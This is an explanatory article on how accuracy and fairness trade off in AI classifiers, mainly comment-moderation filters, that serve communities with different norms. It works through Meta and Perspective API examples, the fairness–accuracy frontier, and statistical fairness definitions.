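# Fairness and accuracy in AI systems that serve communities with different norms

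## What do accuracy and fairness mean when communities have different norms?

Banks use AI systems to score loan applicants, and social media companies use them to decide which posts to take down. Developers usually build these systems to be right as often as possible, and they report how often a system was right as a single percentage. That percentage doesn't show who the mistakes harm. It also depends on people agreeing about what counts as a mistake, and people in different countries, languages and online communities often disagree. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning have formally defined equal treatment in several ways, but most of their definitions are for cases where the right answer is known. A filter for online comments raises both problems and is simple enough to introduce the vocabulary.

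### How a comment filter reaches a decision

The best-known comment filter is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered for free since 2017. A website sends it a comment and receives a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment sections. The service will stop working after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

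A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, here toxic and not toxic. Perspective does only the scoring. Whoever runs the website picks a threshold, and the site hides comments that score above it or sends them to a moderator. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores two emails at 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while 0.95 sends only the first. Which threshold is better depends on more than the score. If losing a legitimate email is worse than seeing some spam, 0.5 is too low.

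Perspective's scores were hard to interpret. Jigsaw had normalised them against a collection of comments that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section, so a score of 0.8 did not mean an 80% chance that a comment was toxic. Researchers who used the tool chose thresholds study by study and often did not report them.

Developers train and test a classifier on cases with known answers, which they get by asking people, called annotators, to read and mark each comment. The recorded answer is called the label. If two annotators call a text offensive and a third calls it normal, majority voting makes the label "offensive" (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, 2021). Some datasets instead record the share of annotators who gave an answer. In a large collection that Jigsaw released, a text that four of five annotators found toxic has the label 0.8. Either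 way, the label summarizes a few people's answers and depends on the question they were asked. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic on either ground alone.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the system's output matches the label, so an accuracy figure can be no more reliable than the labels.

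Sets of comments also differ widely in their base rate, the share that is truly abusive. Arhin and colleagues counted 61% of texts as offensive in one widely used research dataset, HateXplain, and 7% in Jigsaw's. Harmful material is much rarer on a real platform. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20 to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026.

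### Two filters with the same accuracy

Suppose that 20 of 100 comments are abusive and 80 are harmless, and that, for now, everyone agrees which are which. One filter flags 16 of the abusive comments and 8 of the harmless ones. It correctly classifies those 16 and the other 72 harmless comments, so its accuracy is 88%. A second filter flags fewer comments, 8 abusive and none harmless. It correctly classifies those 8 and all 80 harmless comments, so its accuracy is also 88%.

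| | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments flagged, of 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Harmless comments flagged, of 80 | 8 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 0% |
| Precision | 67% | 100% |

The false negative rate is the share of abusive comments that a filter misses, which is 4 of 20 for the first filter and 12 of 20 for the second. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, which is 8 of 80 for the first and 0 of 80 for the second. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are abusive, which is 16 of 24 for the first and 8 of 8 for the second. The two filters could be the same classifier at different thresholds, since raising the threshold generally reduces both correct and mistaken flags.

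A filter that flagged nothing would be 80% accurate on these comments, and even more accurate where abuse is rarer. Suppose only 100 comments in 10,000 are abusive and the first filter keeps the same error rates. It catches 80 abusive comments and flags 990 harmless ones, so its precision drops from 67% to about 7%. Its accuracy is about 90%, compared with 99% for a filter that flags nothing.

The two kinds of error harm different people. The first filter removes eight harmless comments, which harms the people who wrote them, and lets four abusive comments through. The second removes no harmless comments but lets twelve abusive ones reach the people they were meant to hurt. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high false negative rate leaves users unprotected from hate speech, while a high false positive rate limits their chance to express themselves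 and take part in public debate. Both errors can harm the same community. The paper's audit of five commercial filters found that all five let through too much veiled hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and also flagged too much harmless content related to them. For such a community, moving the threshold reduces one harm but increases the other.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has made that trade-off publicly. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would require much higher confidence before its filters took content down. "The reality is that this is a trade-off," he said, as quoted by the policy blog Truth on the Market (2025). Meta had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United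 States, partly by raising thresholds and switching off systems that erred too often, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

Meta reported average precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means that roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also says that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in one quarter of 2025. The two figures are compatible because precision divides by the posts Meta acted on, while the second figure divides by all posts, hundreds of billions of them, nearly all harmless. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 100 million wrongful removals for every hundred billion posts. Meta's *False Positive Volume* points out that the number of mistakes can also grow while precision holds steady, because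 the company acts on more content. Neither figure includes the abuse that Meta missed.

### When the answer is agreed and the errors fall unequally

Suppose that speakers of a minority dialect wrote 20 of the 80 harmless comments, and that 6 of the first filter's 8 mistaken flags were on those 20. The false positive rate is then 30% for these speakers and about 3% (2 in 60) for everyone else, while the filter's overall accuracy is still 88%.

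In this field, a group is a set of people whose treatment someone compares with that of others. The comparison here shows a ninefold gap that the overall figure does not show. Nobody in the example disputes that the 20 comments were harmless. Lending is similar. A borrower either repaid the loan or did not, and both borrower and lender can check, at least for people who received a loan. They can still disagree about whether the model wrongly turned away reliable applicants from one neighbourhood more often than from another, and about how much accuracy, if any, the lender should give up to prevent it.

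People can have that argument only if someone publishes error rates by group. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on users' appeals, recommended in 2024 that Meta release its accuracy assessments in a form that allows comparison across languages and regions. The Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) reports that Meta had not shared the data by June 2026.

### When the answer itself is in dispute

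That decision concerned five posts that Meta had removed as hateful. In one, a Facebook user in Ecuador had called a friend "my cholo". The word has long been an insult in Latin America for indigenous and mestizo people of lower social standing, but others use it with pride, and the user described it as "a simple greeting of affection for a friend." Another post, from India, was about a 19th-century revolutionary named Udaiya Chamar, whose surname is also a casteist slur that Dalit communities have reclaimed. Meta restored all five posts after the Oversight Board raised them. The Board's earlier case, *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, concerned "sapatão", a Brazilian slur for lesbians that the user, a lesbian herself, said she was reclaiming.

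Meta called these removals errors under its own policy, which permits slurs that speakers clearly use about themselves or in an empowering way. To that extent they are like the unequal errors above, because Meta misapplied a settled rule. But the rule itself reflects a choice to treat the word as a slur and its friendly use as an exception that the speaker must make clear. More facts about the post would not settle a disagreement over that choice. Someone who greets friends with "cholo" every day may not consider it a slur, while someone who grew up hearing it as an insult may want no exception.

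Arhin and colleagues contrast offensive text with an image dataset in which someone had labelled a kayak as a dolphin. That label is wrong in every context, whereas whether a text is offensive can depend on the context. The researchers relabelled 100 texts from each of three datasets, asking whether the words alone were offensive, then whether the text could be acceptable in some setting, and then whether it would be acceptable coming from a member of the group it mentioned. The majority label for a text could change with the question. Because the sample was small and the researchers did the labelling themselves, the exercise cannot show how common such texts are, but it does show that anyone who uses a single column of labels has to choose between reasonable questions.

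The choice changes the filter's scores even when its output stays the same. If a second community considers 6 of the first filter's 16 correctly flagged comments to be friendly banter, its labels give 14 abusive comments and 86 harmless ones. By those labels, the filter caught 10 abusive comments and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones. Its accuracy falls from 88% to 82%, its precision falls from 67% to 42%, and its false positive rate rises from 10% to 16%.

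This is why the two conflicts need separate treatment. Where people agree on the answers, a perfect classifier would resolve the conflict, because it would make no errors to distribute. Where they disagree, a classifier can only be perfect relative to one set of labels. A filter that matched the first community on all 100 comments would still be wrong about 6 of them by the second community's labels, and more training data would not change that. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) draw the same distinction between "disparate outcomes" and "disparate beliefs". A question about outcomes is, for example, whether a site removes comments by Black and white users equally often, while a question about beliefs is who should have a say in whether a comment is removed. They point out that in current practice, majority voting usually settles the second question by default, which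 discards the minority's labels before training begins.

Meta's 91% precision figure, for example, measures how consistently the company applies its own rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers check a sample of the content the company acted on and label each item by Meta's policies. If two reviewers disagree, a third breaks the tie. The figure would not change if an entire community thought one of the rules was mistaken.

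### Where norms come from, and what counts as a context

A norm is a community's shared standard of what is acceptable to say or do. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) call a behaviour normative when people in the community conventionally encourage it or discourage its opposite. Some norms are written rules. Others, such as their example of how close to stand to someone in conversation, are norms nobody can state precisely, although members recognise a breach at once. Annotators from outside a community may know its written rules but miss the unwritten ones.

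An auditor can compare error rates for statistical groups such as women or people over 60, but the members of such a group need not share any norms. They disagree, for example, about what is offensive. For this reason, Gordon and colleagues model each annotator separately, so that no group appears to hold a single opinion.

The community whose norms apply to a comment may be a country, as with "cholo" in Ecuador, but national borders don't reliably identify it. Another of the five posts before the Oversight Board was a video in which a user walked through Berlin speaking Turkish and applied a Turkish anti-gay slur to themselves, expecting to shock Turks in the city. German norms have little bearing on that word, and the norms of Turkish speakers in general may differ from those of the user's own circle. Language and dialect therefore matter as well as country. The online community matters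 too. Leibo and colleagues observe that what suits a comedy forum does not suit a company's technical support forum, even when the same people use both. Perspective could not take any of this into account because it scored each text in isolation, giving the same words the same score wherever they appeared.

The consequences of an error also depend on the kind of decision. A false positive from a comment filter removes someone's comment, while one from a medical test can lead to needless treatment, and a false negative can leave a disease untreated. The source of the labels differs too. Whether someone repaid a loan is a matter of record, but a diagnosis is often the judgement of doctors, and Gordon and colleagues count medical diagnosis among the tasks where experts disagree about the correct label. A hospital's system can therefore make more errors for one group of patients than for another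 while the doctors who supplied its labels disagree about which outputs were errors.

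## Why can the most accurate system be unfair to some groups?

Developers who pick the version with the fewest mistakes overall will accept a high error rate in a small community if that prevents a greater number of mistakes in a large one. This can happen even when everyone agrees on the labels and only one phrase is ambiguous.

### One phrase in two communities

Suppose a website receives 1,000 comments, 900 from community A and 100 from community B. One phrase appears in 90 of A's comments, where it is always abusive, and in 40 of B's, where it never is. Everyone agrees about which uses are abusive. The website's abuse filter classifies all other comments correctly, but it has no information about which community a comment comes from, so it must treat the phrase the same way in every comment.

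| Rule for the phrase | Mistakes in A, of 900 | Mistakes in B, of 100 | A's error rate | B's error rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flag | 0 | 40 | 0% | 40% | 96% |
| Never flag | 90 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 91% |
| Flag at random, one time in five | 72 | 8 | 8% | 8% | 92% |
| Flag in A only (requires knowing the community) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Developers who look only at accuracy will build a filter that always flags the phrase. It will be right 96% of the time, and it will wrongly flag 40% of what B's members write. Flagging the phrase at random one time in five gives both communities an average error rate of 8%, but it doubles the number of mistakes from 40 to 80. Few websites would want to treat identical comments differently at random. The random rule is useful here because it shows which results are possible between always and never flagging.

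### Where the unequal errors come from

Accuracy gives every comment equal weight, so a community that writes more comments has more influence on which filter is most accurate. Suppose community A writes 900 comments and community B writes 100, and a phrase that is unacceptable in A but acceptable in B appears in 10% of A's comments and 40% of B's. Ignoring the phrase causes 90 mistakes, all in A, while flagging it causes 40, all in B. The most accurate filter therefore flags it, even though this misjudges 40% of B's comments and ignoring it would misjudge only 10% of A's. If each community wrote 500 comments, flagging the phrase would cause 200 mistakes and ignoring it only 50, so the most accurate filter would ignore it. At these rates, flagging is more accurate only when A writes more than 80% of the comments.

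Group size matters only because one rule has to cover two meanings. The same problem can arise with numbers. In *Algorithm Design*, the economists Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a test on which students from richer families score higher than others of the same ability because they have better access to preparation. An admissions rule that treats equal scores alike will therefore overrate these students or underrate the others.

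Some errors would remain even if each group had its own rule, because the inputs reveal less about one group than about the other. The phrase does not have this problem, since it is a perfect clue for anyone who knows which community they are reading. But research cited by Liang and colleagues found that past spending on health care predicts the needs of White patients better than those of Black patients, and that scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, predict college grades better for students from high-income families. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) cites a similar finding that credit scores predict default less accurately for historically underserved borrowers. A lender needs better information about those borrowers to fix this, because a separate rule would not make their scores more accurate.

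### The fairness–accuracy frontier

Liang and colleagues aim to describe every trade-off that a reasonable designer might choose, without saying which is right. They define each group's error as the average loss among its members. The designer decides what counts as a loss, which in the example is a misclassified comment. One pair of group errors dominates another if neither group's error is higher, the gap between the two errors is no wider, and at least one of these three quantities is smaller. The fairness–accuracy frontier is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates. A pair is achievable if some rule, possibly a random one, produces it from the available inputs, so adding or removing an input can change the frontier.

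If the filter flags the phrase with probability p, A's error is 10% × (1 − p) and B's is 40% × p. As p falls from 1 to 0, the two errors move along a straight line, called the frontier, from 0% and 40% to 10% and 0%. Each step along it lowers one community's error and raises the other's, so no point on it is better for both communities than another. The filter with 96% accuracy is on the frontier despite its 40-point gap, because being on the frontier only means that the designer can't reduce one community's error without increasing the other's.

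Designers with different aims choose different points on the line. A utilitarian designer minimises total errors, which means always flagging the phrase. A Rawlsian designer, named after the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the error rate of whichever community is worse off. An egalitarian designer minimises the gap between the communities' error rates and uses total errors to break ties. Both the Rawlsian and the egalitarian flag the phrase one time in five, because any other rule on the line would widen the gap and push one community's error rate above 8%.

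There are also utilitarians who refuse to weight groups by size. If A's error rate and B's count equally, always flagging has an average of 20% and never flagging has an average of 5%, so this designer ignores the phrase. Equal weight for the two groups doesn't produce equal errors. It moves the whole burden from B to A. A designer who wants to stop in between needs a separate penalty for the gap, and Liang and colleagues proved that a formula of this kind is enough to reach every point on any frontier:

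total loss = a × (A's error) + b × (B's error) + c × (gap between them)

If a and b have population weights of 0.9 and 0.1, always flagging has a loss of 0.04 + 0.4c, and flagging at random one time in five has a loss of 0.08. The random rule is better when c is greater than 0.1.

Machine learning researchers already train systems towards the Rawlsian point, using a method called group distributionally robust optimization. It reduces the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, instead of the average loss over all examples. The developers need to know which group each training example belongs to, even if the finished system never receives that information. In the example, nobody could work out "one time in five" without knowing that the phrase appears in 10% of A's comments and 40% of B's.

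Real filters handle many phrases. Suppose another phrase appears in 45 of A's comments, always as abuse, and in 5 of B's, never as abuse. If the site stops flagging the original phrase, A's error rises by 10 points and B's falls by 40. If it stops flagging the new one, A's rises by 5 and B's falls by 5. A site that wants to help B with the least harm to A should therefore stop flagging the original phrase completely before it makes any exception for the new one. Liang and colleagues proved that frontiers generally have this structure when the designer can use any rule. The designer ranks the inputs by how much changing the decision helps one group per point of harm to the other, then changes the decisions one at a time in that order, randomising only the last.

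Groups with the same error rate can still be treated unequally. Under the random rule, A's 72 mistakes are all abusive comments that stay up, and B's 8 are all harmless comments that the filter flags. Someone who thinks wrongful flagging is twice as bad as missed abuse could count each of B's mistakes double. The gap in loss between the groups would then close if the filter flagged the phrase one time in nine. The framework allows this weighting because designers choose the loss, but it provides no guidance on which loss to choose.

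### When raising both groups' errors can be justified

Designers sometimes propose to narrow a gap between groups by making a system worse for everyone. Liang and colleagues found that whether this can ever make sense depends on the inputs. Each group, A and B, has a best rule, the one that gives it the lowest possible error. The inputs are group-skewed if one group has lower error than the other under its own best rule, and equal or lower error under the other group's best rule. Otherwise they are group-balanced.

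The phrase is a balanced input, meaning that each community has a lower error rate than the other under its own best rule. A's best rule gives errors of 0% for A and 40% for B, and B's best rule gives 10% for A and 0% for B. Suppose the site flags the phrase one time in ten, for errors of 9% for A and 4% for B, and someone proposes a new rule with errors of 10% in both communities. The new rule would close the gap but raise errors in both communities. Flagging the phrase one time in five would also close the gap, with errors of only 8% in both. Balanced inputs always allow a better alternative like this, so a designer who wants low errors and a small gap has no reason to accept the proposal, however much weight they put on fairness.

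With skewed inputs, by contrast, narrowing the gap between groups can require raising both groups' error rates. In an example from Liang and colleagues, groups A and B are the same size, and half the cases in each are positive. The only input is a clue that is always right about A and right 60% of the time about B. Always following the clue gives error rates of 0% for A and 40% for B, the lowest possible for each group. The only way to narrow the gap is to use the clue less. Following it half the time and tossing a coin otherwise gives error rates of 25% and 45%, and always tossing a coin gives 50% for both. All of these results are on the frontier because no rule achieves the same gap with lower errors.

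The Rawlsian follows the clue here, because B is worse off and nothing can bring its error below 40%. The egalitarian instead tosses a coin, which makes the system useless to both groups. With equal weights of 0.5 on the two groups in the formula above, a designer would prefer the coin only if the weight on the gap exceeded 0.75. Some people do have such preferences. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects chose to make an allocation more equal even though it left nobody better off and someone worse off, but they take no position on whether these subjects were right. The published version, *Algorithm Design* (2026), states that lowering accuracy for both groups is justified if and only if the inputs are skewed. "Justified" here means that the choice fits some consistent set of preferences over errors and gaps. The result also assumes that the fairest achievable outcome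 differs from each group's best outcome.

The sources of unequal error described above tend to determine whether the inputs are balanced or skewed. The inputs are balanced if a score means different things in two groups but predicts equally well in each, and skewed if it means the same thing in both but predicts less well in one. Liang and colleagues proved this for predictions scored by squared error. For linear models in which both problems occur at once, Fallah and colleagues showed that the inputs stay balanced as long as the difference in noise between the groups is no larger than the loss each group would suffer under the other's best model. So when communities strongly disagree about what a phrase means, a designer is less likely to have to harm both to treat them equally.

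Liang and colleagues examined which case occurs in practice by using the records of 48,784 hospital patients to predict who would have more than six active chronic illnesses in the following year. They trained one model to be as accurate as possible for White patients and another for Black patients. The model built for White patients had error rates of 1.8% for White patients and 4.9% for Black patients. The model built for Black patients had error rates of 1.9% and 4.2%. Black patients had the higher error rate even under the model built for them, so the inputs were skewed in favor of White patients. In a second dataset, of 101,766 records of patients with diabetes, men and women both had error rates of about 39% under either group's best model, so there was almost no conflict between accuracy and fairness.

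The skew in the hospital data does not necessarily mean that the records are less informative about Black patients. The gap in error rates partly reflects the higher rate of serious illness among Black patients. A rule that predicted no serious illness for anyone would have been wrong for 6% of Black patients and 2% of White patients. Compared with that rule, the model built for Black patients made almost a third fewer errors on Black patients, while the model built for White patients made about a tenth fewer on White patients.

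The choice of fairness measure matters too. Liang and colleagues' main results use the same loss to measure accuracy and fairness. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) derives a separate test for cases where the two measures differ, for example when a designer measures accuracy by mistakes but fairness by whether both groups receive a given decision equally often. If the data fail this test, a designer who values fairness may again have reason to choose a system that is less accurate for both groups.

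### What a filter loses by not knowing the community

A filter with correct information about the community makes no mistakes with the phrase, so it is better than any point on the earlier frontier, whatever the designer's priorities. Even imperfect information would help a great deal. Suppose the filter identifies the community correctly nine times in ten. If it left the phrase alone when it identified the community as B and flagged it about 77% of the time when it identified the community as A, both communities would have an error rate of about 3%. Accuracy would be about 97%, higher than that of the most accurate filter with no information about the community.

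Liang and colleagues proved a general version of this. In their model, a policymaker controls what information a system may use, and a second party, such as a website or a hospital, builds the most accurate system it can from that information. The policymaker can withhold an input, make it coarser or add noise to it. If the inputs are strictly balanced, meaning that each group has a strictly lower error than the other under its own best rule, then banning group identity makes every policymaker worse off. For every result available under the ban, the policymaker could achieve a dominating one if group identity were allowed. If the inputs are not strictly balanced, some policymakers may lose nothing from the ban, provided that the builder would prefer each group's best result to deciding with no information.

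"Every policymaker" here means everyone who judges a system only by the two groups' errors and the gap between them. It excludes people who object to sorting users by community, and it doesn't account for the law. In the United States, for example, Fallah and colleagues note that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is a common reason for lenders to use a single model.

With the clue that works better for A, a utilitarian gains nothing from learning each person's group, because the best rule is to follow the clue for everyone. An egalitarian does gain, because following the clue for B and deliberately ignoring it some of the time for A gives both groups an error of 40% instead of 50%. More generally, when a designer can use a separate rule for each group, the worse-off group gets its lowest possible error everywhere on the frontier. The designer then only has to decide whether to raise the better-off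 group's error, which in this case would help nobody in B.

The same example shows why a policymaker might want to ban an informative input. If the website is designed only to maximize total accuracy and cannot use group identity, it will follow the clue and create a 40-point gap between the groups' error rates. An egalitarian policymaker would rather hide the clue and accept a 50% error rate for everyone. But if the policymaker can adjust the clue separately for each group, hiding it from everyone is a mistake. Liang and colleagues proved that when group identity is available, completely banning another input hurts every policymaker. This holds if the input would change the most accurate decision for at least some members of each group and the builder would prefer each group's best result to having no information.

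This framework can be applied to American universities, which the Supreme Court has barred from using race in admissions. If a university could consider race, it could weigh test scores differently for different applicants, so it would have no reason within this framework to ignore the scores completely. Without that option, it may have a reason to ignore them if it cares enough about the gap between groups. A ban meant to ensure equal treatment can therefore lead a university that cares about fairness to drop test scores as well.

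### How limited data shifts the chosen trade-off

So far the designer has known exactly how often each community uses the phrase. In practice they have to estimate it from labelled comments, and a sample that mirrors the site will contain few from B. Suppose the designer wants equal error rates and labels 100 comments, of which 10 come from B. On average 4 of those 10 will contain the phrase, but about one time in six, 2 or fewer will. A designer who sees 2, and who has estimated A's 10% correctly, will conclude that B uses the phrase in 20% of its comments and will flag the phrase one time in three. The true error rates will then be 6.7% for A and 13.3% for B. Overall accuracy will be 92.7%, compared with 92% if the designer had estimated both rates correctly, so the designer couldn't tell from overall accuracy that the error rates were unequal.

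In an October 2026 revision of their paper, Fallah and colleagues analysed this kind of drift in a standard statistical setting. Groups A and B share one linear model, which multiplies each of a person's features by a coefficient and sums the results to make a prediction. The coefficients that suit one group differ from those that suit the other. The designer chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for A's average squared error, gives the rest to B's, and finds the model with the lowest weighted total. If A is 90% of the population, 0.9 is a natural weight. A designer who wants the two groups to count equally might choose 0.5. With balanced inputs, each weight corresponds to a point on the frontier.

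Suppose a model has a single feature that varies equally in groups A and B. The ideal coefficient is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the designer gives the groups equal weight, so the best compromise is 0.5. Apart from unpredictable noise, each group's squared error is then 0.25. If limited data produce an estimate of 0.6 instead, A's error falls to 0.16 and B's rises to 0.36. B's error is now more than twice A's, but the average, which the designer uses to judge the model, has risen only from 0.25 to 0.26.

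Fallah and colleagues proved that this pattern is general in their model. The compromise minimizes the weighted total error, so a small step away from it changes that total very little. But it does not minimize either group's own error, so the same step can raise one group's error and lower the other's substantially. In any one dataset, estimation error can benefit at most one group, and the other must lose enough to leave the weighted total no better. Under simplifying assumptions about the features, and with enough data, the two groups are about equally likely to be the one that gains.

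Some of the unevenness remains after averaging over many datasets. An error in a coefficient leads to larger prediction errors for a group whose feature varies more, because the model multiplies the coefficient error by larger numbers. Fallah and colleagues simulated two groups with 30 observations each and found that error rose more for the group whose features were two and a half times as spread out. When they gave both groups the same spread but different numbers of observations, 50 and 30, the errors rose by about the same amount. Equal numbers of training examples therefore don't guarantee that estimation error affects both groups equally.

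The researchers also worked out which weight would have produced the closest point on the true frontier. In their simulations, this weight was higher than the one the designer chose when the chosen weight on A was low, and lower when it was high. A designer who strongly favours either group will therefore, on average, get a model that balances the two groups more evenly than intended.

### How many labels to collect from each group

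A designer with a fixed budget can reduce these costs by choosing whose cases to label. The best division depends on what the designer already knows about the groups' features. Many organisations know a lot. A lender has the application forms of everyone who applied, even though it learns about repayment from only some of them, and a website has far more unlabelled comments than labelled ones. In this situation, Fallah and colleagues advise collecting labels in roughly this ratio:

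labels from A ÷ labels from B = (A's weight × A's noise) ÷ (B's weight × B's noise)

Noise here means how much outcomes typically vary in ways the features cannot predict. A group whose features vary more also gets a larger share of the labels. If groups A and B have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and are otherwise alike, a budget of 1,000 labels divides into 900 for A and 100 for B. If B's outcomes are twice as noisy as A's, B should get about 180. The rule resembles one survey statisticians have used since the 1930s to assign more interviews to groups that are larger or more varied.

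A designer who doesn't know how the features are distributed has another problem. The right compromise between two sets of coefficients depends on how much the features vary in each group, so a mistake about either group's features leads to the wrong compromise. The further apart the groups' ideal coefficients are, the more harm that mistake does. Because not knowing A's features does the same kind of harm as not knowing B's, the remedy is to collect similar amounts of data from both. When the groups are similar, the formula above is still a good guide. As they diverge, the best division of the data moves towards half and half, even if the designer gives one group most of the weight. Fallah and colleagues found this shift in simulations as they increased the difference between the groups.

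A designer can label extra comments from B without giving more weight to errors on B's comments. The extra labels help the designer find out what the chosen trade-off requires. When a comment filter serves communities with very different usage, a sample that mirrors the traffic is likely to contain too few comments from the smaller communities.

The formulas minimise upper limits on the expected loss and assume that every label costs the same and neither sample is very small. The main results cover two groups and linear models. The same kinds of distortion appear in an extension to related models, including logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions. Fallah and colleagues did not study the large neural networks that now do much content moderation, so the ratios are at best a starting point for those systems.

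Limited data also make it harder for an outsider to tell whether a system is on the frontier. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, developed statistical tests that a rejected job applicant could use to argue that the employer had a fairer alternative of comparable accuracy. These tests require outcomes for a random sample of people, but lenders see repayment only from borrowers they approved, and courts see how defendants behave on bail only when a judge grants it. Liu and colleagues therefore extended the method to cases where many outcomes are missing. When accuracy means few mistakes and fairness means similar rates of favourable decisions, they can sometimes show that an existing system falls short of the frontier whatever the missing outcomes were. They can then construct one replacement that, in every such case, is more accurate for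 both groups and no less fair. They are still developing the software and have not yet published applications to real data.

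## Which definitions of fairness exist, and why can they not all be met at once?

The fairness–accuracy frontier compares groups by their overall error rates. An overall error rate mixes false positives with false negatives, so most researchers who define fairness compare narrower rates. When groups have different base rates, a system can almost never equalise all of these rates at once, so someone has to choose which ones to equalise.

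Suppose communities A and B each post 100 comments, and everyone agrees that 50 of A's and 20 of B's are abusive. The table compares two filters that make the same decisions about A's comments. One has equal precision in both communities, and the other has equal error rates.

| | A, either filter | B, equal-precision filter | B, equal-error filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments flagged | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
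| Harmless comments flagged | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Share of all comments flagged | 50% | 20% | 32% |

In each community, four in five of the equal-precision filter's flags are correct, but it flags harmless comments four times as often in A as in B. The equal-error filter removes that gap by wrongly flagging 12 more comments in B, so half of its flags there are mistakes. Members of A can reasonably object to the first filter, and members of B to the second.

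### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) lists eleven statistical criteria of fairness that researchers have proposed. The best known belong to three families, called independence, separation and sufficiency. In the formulas below, G is the group a case belongs to, Y is the true answer (1 for abusive, 0 for harmless), S is the system's score and D is its decision (1 for a flag, 0 for none). The bar "|" means "among cases where", so P(D = 1 | G = a) is the share of group a's cases that the system flags.

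Independence means that decisions have no statistical connection to group membership. The usual version is demographic parity:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

Demographic parity is most appealing when the decision hands out something valuable. If every group should share in loans or university places, the mix of groups among recipients should resemble the mix among applicants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the rule well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. The rule's main weakness is that it ignores whether the decisions are right. A perfect filter would flag 50 comments in A and 20 in B, which violates demographic parity. A filter that flagged 20 of A's abusive comments and 20 random comments from B would satisfy it, although on average 16 of the 20 from B would be harmless.

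Separation compares only cases with the same true answer. Among them, decisions should have no connection to group. For yes-or-no decisions this is equalized odds:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

The condition for y = 0 makes false positive rates equal across groups, and the condition for y = 1 makes false negative rates equal. The moral idea is that people who behave the same way should face the same risk of a mistake. The weakness is that error rates also depend on how many borderline cases a group has, which may have nothing to do with how the system treats its members.

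Hardt and colleagues, who named equalized odds in 2016, also proposed a weaker rule called equal opportunity, which keeps only the condition for y = 1:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

Equal opportunity was designed for decisions such as lending, where a positive case is someone who would repay, so the rule gives such applicants the same chance of a loan in every group. In content moderation a positive case is an abusive comment, so the same rule protects the targets of abuse. Protecting people who post harmless comments would require equal false positive rates. The equal-precision filter satisfies equal opportunity despite its fourfold gap in wrongful flags, because the rule restricts only differences in how often abuse is missed.

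Sufficiency reverses the comparison. Among cases with the same decision or the same score, the true answer should have no connection to group. For decisions, the usual version is equal precision, also called predictive parity:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b)

For scores, it is calibration within groups:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g

Both definitions rest on the idea that a flag or a score should be equally good evidence about everyone. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of abuse in A and a 40% chance in B, moderators would have reason to treat the same score differently in each community, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. However, precision does not count the abuse that a filter misses.

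Calibration has a different weakness in that very crude scores can satisfy it. A filter that scored every comment in A at 0.5 and every comment in B at 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated, even though it judged each comment only by the community it came from. In a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the statistician Sharad Goel made the general point that calibration is usually desirable but does little to guarantee equitable decisions.

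### Definitions for individuals and overlapping groups

A system can equalise two groups' averages while treating particular members of either group badly. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Dwork and colleagues therefore proposed individual fairness, the requirement that a system treat similar people similarly:

difference in treatment between i and j ≤ d(i, j)

Here d(i, j) is a distance that measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task. If two comments are 0.1 apart, a filter's chances of flagging them may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Someone has to choose the distance, which is difficult because two communities that disagree about whether a word is a slur will also disagree about how far apart a friendly and a hostile use of it are. The rule also limits only differences in treatment, so a filter that flags everything satisfies it. Eva argues in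 *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* that group-level measures are at least as good at diagnosing algorithmic bias.

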